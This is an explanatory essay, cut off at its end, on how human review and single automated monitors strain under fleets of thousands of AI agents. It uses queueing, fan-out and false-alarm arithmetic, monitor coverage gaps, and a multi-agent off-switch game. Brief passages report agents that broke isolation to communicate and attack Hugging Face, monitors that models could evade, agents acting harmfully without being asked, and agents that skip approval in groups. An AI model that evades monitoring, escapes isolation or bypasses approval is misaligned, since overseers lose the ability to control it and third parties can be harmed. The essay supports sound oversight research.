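# Why central safety mechanisms strain under thousands of AI agents, and the proposed alternatives

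## The claim, and what makes a safety mechanism central

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step towards a task, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write and test software, answer customers' questions and sort documents, and a single company may run thousands at once. Most safeguards on these agents are central, meaning that each depends on a single person or program. For example, one person approves risky actions, one program checks the logs, or one operator can switch off every agent. Some AI safety researchers claim that these safeguards fail when there are thousands of agents, or when agents with different owners interact, and they propose that several parties share the work.

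The loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers a question and waits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The software around the model, which the study calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The harness is a natural place for a safeguard because it can hold an action until someone approves it.

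A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what one another do or know, for example through messages or a shared file. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company taking on staff. A human-resources agent processes the new hire, an IT agent provides access to the company's systems, and a finance agent sets up the pay. If the human-resources agent records the wrong job title, the other two agents can do their jobs correctly and still give a junior clerk an administrator's access and a manager's salary. Tests of the IT agent or the finance agent alone would find nothing wrong, which is why Reid and colleagues warn that safe agents do not guarantee a safe collection of agents.

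### Four safety functions

A safety function is a job a safeguard does: watching, authorising, stopping, or investigating and correcting. An agent that repairs broken software builds overnight can illustrate all four.

Watching means keeping the agent's activity visible to a person or system able to judge it. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running unattended agents, logs each tool call and its result, and security teams can feed that log into their own monitoring software, according to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026). Authorising means deciding beforehand what the agent may do. For an agent that fixes builds, Anthropic suggests allowing only two hosts, the code server and the software package registry, and the system blocks requests to all others. Authorising can also happen one action at a time, as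 when an engineer must approve each change before it reaches the live product.

Stopping means ending activity already under way. An operator kills the process, or revokes the agent's credentials so that its next request fails. Investigating and correcting come afterwards. For example, an engineer notices in the morning that a test is missing, uses the log to trace the deletion to one agent, restores the test and rewrites the instruction that led to the mistake.

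An overseer is any person or AI system that does any of this work. A monitor is an automated overseer that reads agents' actions or reasoning and raises alerts. Reid and colleagues divide the field differently, into attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation, and their "oversight" includes both watching and intervening. Separating the two is useful because an operator may want many parties to watch but only one to have the power to stop agents.

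### Three senses of "central"

A central mechanism is a safety function that one person, system or organisation performs for every agent in a population. In a distributed mechanism, several parties share the function, and no single party is needed for every decision. The distinction is less clear in practice because a mechanism can be central in different ways. It may have a single decision-maker, such as a reviewer or monitor that rules on every action. Its software may run in a single place. Or a single party may have the authority to write the rules, overrule a decision or turn the mechanism off.

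A safety mechanism can be distributed in one respect and central in another. Suppose five monitors vote on each risky action, with a quorum (the number that must agree before a decision takes effect) of three. Decision-making is distributed, but if all five run on one server, a power cut stops them all. If one administrator can edit their instructions, an attacker who steals that administrator's password can change how all five vote.

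Anthropic's managed service is a commercial example. Customers could already host the sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent's code runs, while Anthropic ran everything else, including the handling of credentials and the record of what each agent did. Help Net Security reports that a self-hosted version, in private beta since 12 November 2026, lets the customer run the server, the database of session histories and the workers that execute the agents' tools. The software's operation is now distributed across customers, so a crash at one doesn't affect another's agents. Each customer also controls which hosts are permitted. But Anthropic still designs the software, so a design flaw would affect everyone who installed it. Within a single customer, the system is still central, because the company sets the rules for all its agents and keeps all their histories in one database.

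Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes nearly the reverse mix at an email-security company. All the agents on its platform run inside one shared harness, which supplies model access and monitoring, while separate teams decide each agent's task and what evidence it may use. An improvement to a shared tool reaches every agent that uses it, and a defect would too. Engineers call such a defect a common cause, meaning one fault, such as a flaw in a shared model, that makes several safeguards fail together.

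### The argument and its missing premise

Matias Chenu Melchior, who proposes a safety architecture for populations of thousands of agents, argues against central mechanisms because they create single points of failure and because humans have limited capacity for oversight.

1. Load: the work of oversight grows with the number of agents.
2. Capacity: human ability to do that work does not grow with it.
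3. Single point: a function that one mechanism performs has a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone disables the protection of the whole system.
4. Conclusion: several parties should therefore share the safety functions.

Load and capacity are empirical premises, and both depend first on the number of agents. Companies publish few counts, but Anthropic released one in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the number as over 30,000.

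In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments with ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports this figure in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The same investigation found that about 1,200 of the agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Some of these agents went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

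The newest figure comes from Abnormal AI, whose agents completed about 77,800 investigations a day between 29 September and 28 October 2026. That daily total doesn't directly measure how many agents work at once. If, for illustration, each investigation took five minutes, about 270 would be in progress at any moment.

Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations own several agents but rarely connect them by design. Some coding tools were an exception because they have one agent hand sub-tasks to others.

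A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, would take 5 million actions a day, or about 58 per second. By comparison, Anthropic's systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or over 32 million a day, though an "action" and a "decision" may not be quite the same unit.

Doubling the fleet doubles its actions but roughly quadruples the possible contacts between agents. A fleet of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 agents form 49,995,000 pairs and 20,000 form 199,990,000. Most of those pairs will never exchange anything, so the formula gives the maximum number of pairs an overseer might have to consider, not an estimate of the real load.

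Agents' total output, then, does grow with their number, but the amount that reaches a person need not. Mint reports that every agent action on Anthropic's platform passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 per billion. A separate system examines activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 cases to humans. A small team can review 50 cases a week, but it relies on the software to choose the right ones.

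Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more than their overseers can examine properly. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the agents employees ran interactively logged six hours for every employee hour. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

The six-to-one ratio compares running time, not work done. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the study assumes a 40-hour week for people and adds up the active time of agents and their subagents, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. Diario TI also reports that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for new instructions, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*,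 gives that figure as the share of session delays that came from waiting for human input. On either reading, people hold the agents up, but the agents are mostly waiting for direction rather than for a safety check.

Capacity can also grow. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees at Anthropic have begun to build tools that show them what their agents are doing. A firm can also hire more reviewers. The claim that capacity "does not grow" is therefore too strong. The evidence, at least from one company at the leading edge of adoption, better supports the claim that capacity grows more slowly than the number of agents, which is enough for the argument.

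The premise that a central mechanism has a single point of failure is partly a matter of definition, since agents with only one monitor are unmonitored when it fails. Whether a real central mechanism has such a part depends on its engineering. An operator can keep a spare copy of the monitor on another server, under the same authority, so that losing one server does no harm. Engineers can also make the agents halt whenever the monitor stops responding, so that an outage stops work but leaves the protection intact. Neither measure helps when the monitor is running normally but its judgments are wrong, because the spare copy will make the same errors.

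The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. The premises about load and capacity are reasons against having humans review everything, but not against using a single automated monitor, which is fully central and can read millions of actions a day. The single-point premise is a reason against having only one of anything, and adding a second reviewer would address it even if both reviewers were exhausted. The argument also has to show that, for the function in question, a distributed mechanism does better than the best available central one, by enough to justify its drawbacks.

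That comparison is also an empirical premise, and the most contestable of the four. Five monitors built on similar models may share the same blind spots, a pattern that Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse when it occurs among agents. A voting member may behave arbitrarily and even send different messages to different parties, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. Extra overseers also need maintenance and supervision. Distribution could easily prove better for watching agents but worse for stopping them.

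### One owner, several owners, no common authority

The argument also depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs an internal pipeline for processing claims. The owner can reach all its agents and may centralise or distribute any safety function, so the argument is about which choice works better and depends mostly on the comparison premise. The counts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Abnormal AI all belong to this tier.

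Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared setting, such as a marketplace, under rules that they have agreed or that a mediating party sets. Each organisation can inspect and halt only its own agents. A central mechanism over the whole population exists only if the members create one, for instance by letting the marketplace's operator suspend any participant. Central oversight therefore depends on the members' consent as well as on human capacity, and competing firms have reasons to keep even a capable outside overseer away from their agents' logs.

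In open environments, agents deal with unknown counterparties on public infrastructure, with no central authority and only voluntary standards. The patchwork AGI hypothesis also assumes this setting. It holds that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single model. No party can watch or stop every agent in an open environment, so the case for distributed safety mechanisms barely depends on the premises about load and single points of failure. However, it is unclear whether any distributed mechanism would be strong enough. An organisation that sends agents into open environments also still faces the narrower problem of supervising its own fleet.

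## How human review runs out of capacity

Suppose the agent that repairs software builds decides to delete a folder on a server that several teams share. The model outputs the delete command, and the harness holds it and sends a request to a human reviewer. The agent is idle until the reviewer answers. The reviewer first has to deal with earlier requests, then work out what task the agent is doing, whether anyone still needs the folder and whether a backup exists. If the reviewer approves, the harness runs the command. Otherwise, it passes the refusal back to the model, and the agent looks for another way to fix the build.

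### The load formula

The review work in a day is the product of four numbers:

review minutes = agents × actions per agent × share sent for review × minutes per review

If 1% of the 5 million daily actions in the example fleet of 10,000 agents go to human review, reviewers receive 50,000 requests a day. At one minute each, these take about 833 hours, so keeping up would require at least 105 people working eight hours a day without a break.

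The result depends heavily on the last two numbers, which are the hardest to know in advance. If a proper review takes five minutes, the fleet needs 521 reviewers. Ten reviewers can look at only 4,800 requests a day, or about one action in 1,000. If people reviewed only the actions a monitor blocked, and it blocked them at the same rate as Anthropic's internal monitor, they would see about 106 cases a day from the example fleet, less than two hours' work for one person.

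### Why the queue lengthens early

The load formula gives an average, but requests come in bursts. Suppose one reviewer can clear 60 requests an hour and takes them in order. Suppose also that requests arrive independently and at random, and that review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. If the reviewer can clear μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the mean time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

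| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 45 | 75% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |

At 54 requests an hour, the reviewer still has six free minutes an hour, but those minutes fall in quiet spells and can't be saved for busy ones. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing. Each agent in the example fleet makes five requests a day, so it would spend 50 minutes a day waiting at 54 requests an hour and five hours a day at 59.

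Real queues differ from this model. Agents working on the same fault may all ask at once, which makes waits longer, while reviews of uniform length make them shorter. Sharing a queue also shortens waits. Two reviewers who share one queue of 108 requests an hour answer in 5.3 minutes on average, against 10 minutes if each has a separate queue of 54. Splitting the reviewers into independent teams would therefore lengthen waits, which is a small argument for keeping the queue central even when many people serve it.

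### How many agents one person can supervise

Many people who run agents don't approve each action. They start several agents, check on them in turn and redirect any that have gone wrong. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle this way the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, which they treat more broadly as "interaction effort", is what the person must spend to get it working well again. Each robot takes up a fraction of the person's attention equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

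fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. The added 1 is the agent the person is attending to while the other five work. At that rate, the example fleet of 10,000 agents needs 1,667 supervisors. For one person to supervise all 10,000 at four minutes each, every agent would have to work well unattended for almost 28 days.

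Neglect time is rising for the longest runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. If each stretch of work needs four minutes of human attention, fan-out for the longest runs would rise from about 7 to about 12. Observed fan-out is in the same range or lower. In the robot-training system that *HELP* (2026) describes, two people supervise twelve robots, one on the floor and one at a remote-control station. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four coding sessions open at once.

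The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured neglect time in advance by leaving simulated robots alone, and the figures came out much higher than in actual use. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave short instructions because they didn't trust it with long ones. Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer in a larger group. Past some point, extra robots add nothing to the work done and may reduce it by demanding attention. The formula also treats the robots as independent, so it leaves out the time a supervisor spends working out how one agent's mistake has affected another.

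### Attention fails before the queue does

Reid and colleagues list oversight saturation among the failures of multi-agent systems. Saturation is visible when the queue of requests grows, but reviewers can also shorten the queue by looking at each request less closely. If the reviewer in the example spent 10 seconds on each request instead of a minute, the mean time to an answer at 54 requests an hour would fall from 10 minutes to 12 seconds. A manager who tracked only waiting times would mistake this less careful review for an improvement.

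Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes reviewers look less closely. So does approval fatigue, in which people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Over months, reviewers may also lose the skill to judge the work, because the agent now does the tasks they used to practise on. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators competent and leaves them with the rare emergencies, where practice matters most.

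Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person who approves an agent's actions is often also the person who wants the task finished, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. They add that this could also damage the models. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reward confident summaries over accurate ones. The long-term loss of skill among people who review agents is still a prediction, because this is a position paper and much of its evidence about lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

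The evidence on approval fatigue is more direct. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they still suggest that people engage far more with a question about the whole task than with the hundredth question about a single command.

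Anthropic ran a controlled study to test whether people notice danger. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which judges each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

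The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but unless the dangerous command's position was randomized, some of it could arise because testers who get through 50 prompts differ from those who don't. The early rate matters more, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure, and a lighter workload would fix only part of it.

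Real reviewers might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Anthropic was also testing a product it was about to make the default. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly, because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier.

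As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible and saves a great deal of attention. But users often interrupt after the agent has acted, when they can still undo a bad edit but it is too late to stop an email. On Anthropic's wider developer platform, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where a reviewer would have the most to understand.

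### Ways to relieve the reviewers

Triage by risk is the most widely used remedy. In Anthropic's version for Claude Code, reading a file needs no check. Editing a file inside the project doesn't either, because version control can undo the edit. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier. The engineer with three or four sessions does something similar by hand, individually reviewing only the work that affects other teams.

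Triage reduces the number of actions people must review, but perhaps not by enough. In a sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, the example fleet would still produce 40,000 requests a day, which would require 83 reviewers. The operator would have to rank the irreversible actions as well. Only software can rank millions of actions, and it would miss some risky ones and raise false alarms about others. Triaging actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up across several routine ones, as when a wrong job title leads to the wrong salary.

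Reviewers could instead look at larger pieces of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit and then show all its changes together. People reject plans at a high rate, which suggests that they would pay more attention to such a review. It wouldn't necessarily save time, because one five-minute review per agent per day would still take the example fleet's reviewers 50,000 minutes. Approving a plan in advance is also risky because the agent may not follow it.

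#### Agents that learn when to ask

An agent could also decide for itself when it needs human oversight. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a two-player game. At each step, the agent chooses to act alone ("play") or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust it or oversee. The action goes ahead unchanged unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can change or stop it.

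In the version they test, both players receive the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small costs for asking and for overseeing. For a single step, if oversight always prevents the harm, asking is worthwhile when

probability of harm × penalty > cost of asking + cost of overseeing

In one experiment, the penalty was 50 and each cost was 0.1, so under this simplified rule the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.4%.

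Overman and Bayati also prove a more general result for Markov potential games, in which one shared function tracks what either player gains or loses by changing behaviour. If the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often, then whenever the agent gains by acting alone, the human does not lose by it. The guarantee weakens quickly if the two players want different things. If each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on future rewards, or 400κ when γ is 0.99.

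They then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and only 3.9% of safe ones, but even that would overwhelm the example fleet's reviewers. If nearly all of the fleet's 5 million daily actions are safe, asking at 3.9% of them produces about 195,000 requests a day, which would take 406 people to review. A higher penalty for asking might reduce that number, but the agent might then fail to ask at more of the risky points.

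The experiment also leaves out the weaknesses of human review. The "human" was a model that doesn't get tired, the researchers had marked the risky points in advance, and overseeing a request always led to a safe step. The human also can't intervene unless the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose that rule to study what makes an agent defer. The method therefore suits cooperative agents and offers no protection against one that hides what it is doing. In practice, Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but could not say whether it stops at the right moments.

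#### Sampling and seeded errors

People can review a random sample of actions to estimate how the fleet behaves, instead of checking every risky action. This is good for finding recurring faults but nearly useless for preventing a rare disaster. One reviewer can check a sample of 500 actions in a little over eight hours. If one action in 100 has a fault, a perfect reviewer has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and a reviewer who notices only 13.6% of faults still has about an even chance. But an error that happens once in 5 million actions has a one in 10,000 chance of being in the sample, and even then the reviewer would see it only after it had happened.

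Mitchell and colleagues propose testing reviewers by planting known mistakes among the agent's outputs. Misses would trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They don't test the idea, but the study with 1,053 testers used the same technique and found a weakness that approval rates alone could not have revealed. If one request in 20 contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 480 requests a day sees about 50 planted errors in two days, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. These requests take up 5% of the reviewer's capacity. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors and still miss real ones.

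#### Slower agents or more reviewers

An operator can also protect reviewers by limiting the agents. Ten reviewers kept no more than 90% busy can handle 4,320 requests a day. If each agent makes five requests a day, that supports 864 agents, and the other 9,136 in the example fleet must stop or work without review. Claude Code has a narrower limit of this kind. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and turn to a person. If no person is available, the program ends.

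Of these remedies, only load limits guarantee time for each review, but they also reduce output the most. Anthropic reports that business customers using the classifier submit about 25% more code changes, which gives some idea of the pressure against making agents wait. A load limit that each user can switch off will not last long, because users already turn off prompts they find tiresome. About 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

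Hiring more reviewers avoids that loss of output, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend shifts and rotation so that nobody reviews for too long. They also recommend choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approval. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, want schools and employers to teach oversight to everyone, so that people in ordinary jobs can recognise when an AI system needs scrutiny. They offer a theory but no data. Wider training could improve each reviewer's judgment, but review hours would still grow in proportion to the number of agents.

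Extra reviewers could also check the same request. If each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 15 would have to examine every request to match the classifier's 89%. The example fleet would then need roughly 1,560 reviewers. This estimate is optimistic because tired reviewers will probably mistake the same commands for harmless ones.

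## What a single automated monitor can and cannot see

An operator can add monitoring capacity by renting more computers, which is quicker than hiring and training another thousand reviewers. With enough copies running, one monitor can read all 5 million of the example fleet's daily actions, but it also has to judge each one correctly and in time.

### From log to alert

When the agent in the earlier example tries to delete a shared folder, the harness logs the command with the agent's identity, its task and the time. The monitor then scores the entry for risk. It may be a classifier, usually a small and fast model, or a full language model that reads the agent's recent history. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alert, and the harness may hold the command. The alert goes to a more capable model or a person, who dismisses it or stops the agent.

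Logging and scoring each action takes about the same amount of computing, so the cost of monitoring grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Monitoring a fleet ten times larger costs about ten times as much, but this remains the same share of what the agents cost to run.

That share can be small. Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers to check its models' outputs for policy violations. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the company cut the computing overhead of these classifiers from 23% to about 1%. A lightweight check now reads all traffic, and only the small part it flags goes on to analysis that takes more computing. If each action in the example fleet cost one cent, the agents would cost $50,000 a day, and the same change would reduce the daily monitoring bill from $11,500 to $500. Judging an agent's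 action may cost more than judging a chatbot's answer, however, because the monitor often has to process the agent's earlier actions too.

The main exception to proportional growth is a monitor that rereads an agent's history. If it rereads the day's log so far at each of the agent's 500 actions, it reads 125,250 entries instead of 500. The amount of reading then rises with the square of the session's length, but still only in proportion to the number of agents. Storing the logs adds further expense. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank, but they give no figure.

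Developers publish less about coverage, the share of agent activity that a monitor reads. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how AI labs monitor their internal coding agents. In one arrangement, a single frontier model, sometimes at its highest reasoning setting, monitors almost all the traffic. The unmonitored traffic comes mostly from bespoke or local setups. If "almost all" meant 99%, the example fleet would have 100 unmonitored agents taking 50,000 actions a day. The labs also know of ways a model could disable or evade its monitoring that they have not fully fixed.

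Outside assessors have found larger gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls to subagents and all traffic outside Claude Code. Anthropic's claim that a monitor checks every action on its most-used internal platform may still be true, because it covers only one platform and the company may have closed the gaps since. No developer currently discloses what fraction of its internal agent activity it monitors. At OpenAI, the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so their accuracy made no difference.

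### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose 5 of the example fleet's 5 million daily actions are harmful. The monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 4 harmful actions and raises about 5,000 false alerts. Only one alert in 1,251 is for a harmful action, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of all actions correctly.

The general formula is

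share of alerts that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When harm is this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. A monitor that caught all 5 harmful actions would still have only one real alert in 1,001, whereas cutting false alarms tenfold would raise the share to one in 126. The problem eases if harm is more common. With 500 harmful actions a day, about one alert in 14 would be real.

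At one minute per alert, 11 reviewers would need a full day to check 5,004 alerts, and at least seven of them would see only false alarms. Security teams already work in similar conditions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts who defend company networks face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout. Alerts about agents may also require specialist knowledge. For example, a reviewer at a bank may have to decide whether an agent rejected a customer for a defensible reason or a discriminatory one.

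A second check can remove most of the false alerts before they reach a person. Suppose it costs 100 times as much per action as the first check, confirms 90% of the harmful actions it receives, and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The table also includes a looser first check, which catches 95% of harmful actions but flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, of 5 | False alerts reaching people | Computing cost |
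|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 4.0 | 5,000 | 1 |
| First check, then second | 3.6 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Looser first check, then second | 4.3 | 500 | 2 |

The second check costs little because it runs on only one action in 1,000, but it can't catch anything the first check missed. An operator who wants to catch more harm has to make the first check flag more actions and pay for the extra work. For this reason, *ScopeJudge* (2026), which evaluates monitors for agents that test computer systems by attacking them, recommends two settings. One keeps the catch rate high at low cost, and the other catches as much as possible before false alarms overwhelm the real ones. A missed violation does more damage than a false alarm, because the violation goes ahead while the false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person. But large numbers of false alarms cause approval fatigue.

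The table probably overstates how well the second check works. The harmless actions that reach it are the ones the first check mistook for dangerous, and a similar model may make the same mistake. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of them instead of 1%, people would still receive about 1,000 false alerts a day.

Real monitors can raise far fewer false alarms than this example assumes. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked one in 47,000 decisions, so even if every block were a mistake, its false-alarm rate would be 47 times lower than 0.1%. But a monitor can also have a low block rate because it misses a lot, and the published figures don't include misses. The closest evidence is the 89% catch rate of the classifier in Claude Code, which Anthropic measured on clearly dangerous commands. Subtler harm is presumably harder to catch.

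Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error but cannot eliminate both for every possible program. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no guardrail can block all the programs that behave like a given dangerous one while letting every other program through. A related proof shows that no monitor can correctly predict in every case whether an agent will take a dangerous step. An agent could run a harmless program and take the dangerous step only if that program finishes, and no general method can determine for every program whether it will finish.

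Real agents have limited memory and time, which makes the question answerable in principle. Franco and Gershenson show that it is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. These worst-case results show that some agent will defeat any given monitor, but not how often ordinary agents will. A monitor that erred once in a billion actions would be consistent with the theorems and would satisfy most operators.

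### Harm that no single log contains

In the earlier example of the new employee, a monitor that reads only the IT agent's log sees a valid request for an administrator's account. To find the mistake, it would have to compare the request with the employment contract, which only the human-resources agent has read.

A fleet of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, while the example fleet of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. A monitor that compared every pair of daily logs would read each agent's log 9,999 times, and its workload would grow faster than the agents' own work as the fleet expanded.

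Even if each of the fleet's 5 million daily actions were a message to one other agent, the messages could connect at most a tenth of the pairs of agents. The monitor's difficulty is therefore identifying which log entries to read together, which is hardest when agents affect one another through a shared file or database without exchanging messages.

#### Agents that defer alone but not together

Results from testing single agents can also be wrong for a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The paper builds on the off-switch game, a 2017 model in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off.

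Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a person who approves the action only when it is good, the average rises to 2. An agent that is uncertain about what people want therefore has a reason to wait.

An agent has less reason to wait for a person's approval if that person makes mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues model the agent's estimate of an action's value as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the person's tendency to err as β. The agent prefers to wait only when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, that range runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Doubling β halves the range, so an agent that expects a tired reviewer to approve actions carelessly prefers to wait in fewer cases.

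In the paper's two-agent example, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. The table shows system A's payoffs, and system B's mirror them.

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| A switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B is off, A does better by waiting, so A is corrigible on its own. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither gains by changing course alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. But if A expects B to act, A gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, and B faces the same choice, so both acting is a second Nash equilibrium. If A assumes that B will either act or wait, it will act without approval when it puts the chance of B acting above two-thirds.

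Agrawal and colleagues count a group as corrigible only if it is an equilibrium for all agents to wait and every agent prefers waiting in every equilibrium. The test is strict, since the two systems fail it even though waiting gives them their best outcome.

The cable example is only an illustration, because its two countries have competing interests, whereas all agents in the formal model receive the same payoff. The agents also choose simultaneously, and each knows the other's fixed beliefs. If the values of their actions simply add up, agents that are corrigible alone remain so in a group of any size. If the actions reinforce or interfere with each other, they may not. With σ and β at 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent whose action has an expected value of 0.4 will wait. But if the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, the first agent's contribution is worth 0.55 if the other agent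 acts, so it prefers to act as well.

The theorem concerns incentives in a small model, and the paper reports no experiments with real agents. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether larger groups do worse and whether communication would help. The result is more relevant to testing than to monitoring. An operator who tested each agent alone would have had no warning, but a monitor can see in an agent's own log that it skipped approval, and a harness that holds the action until a person answers removes the option to skip it.

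#### When the missing part is information

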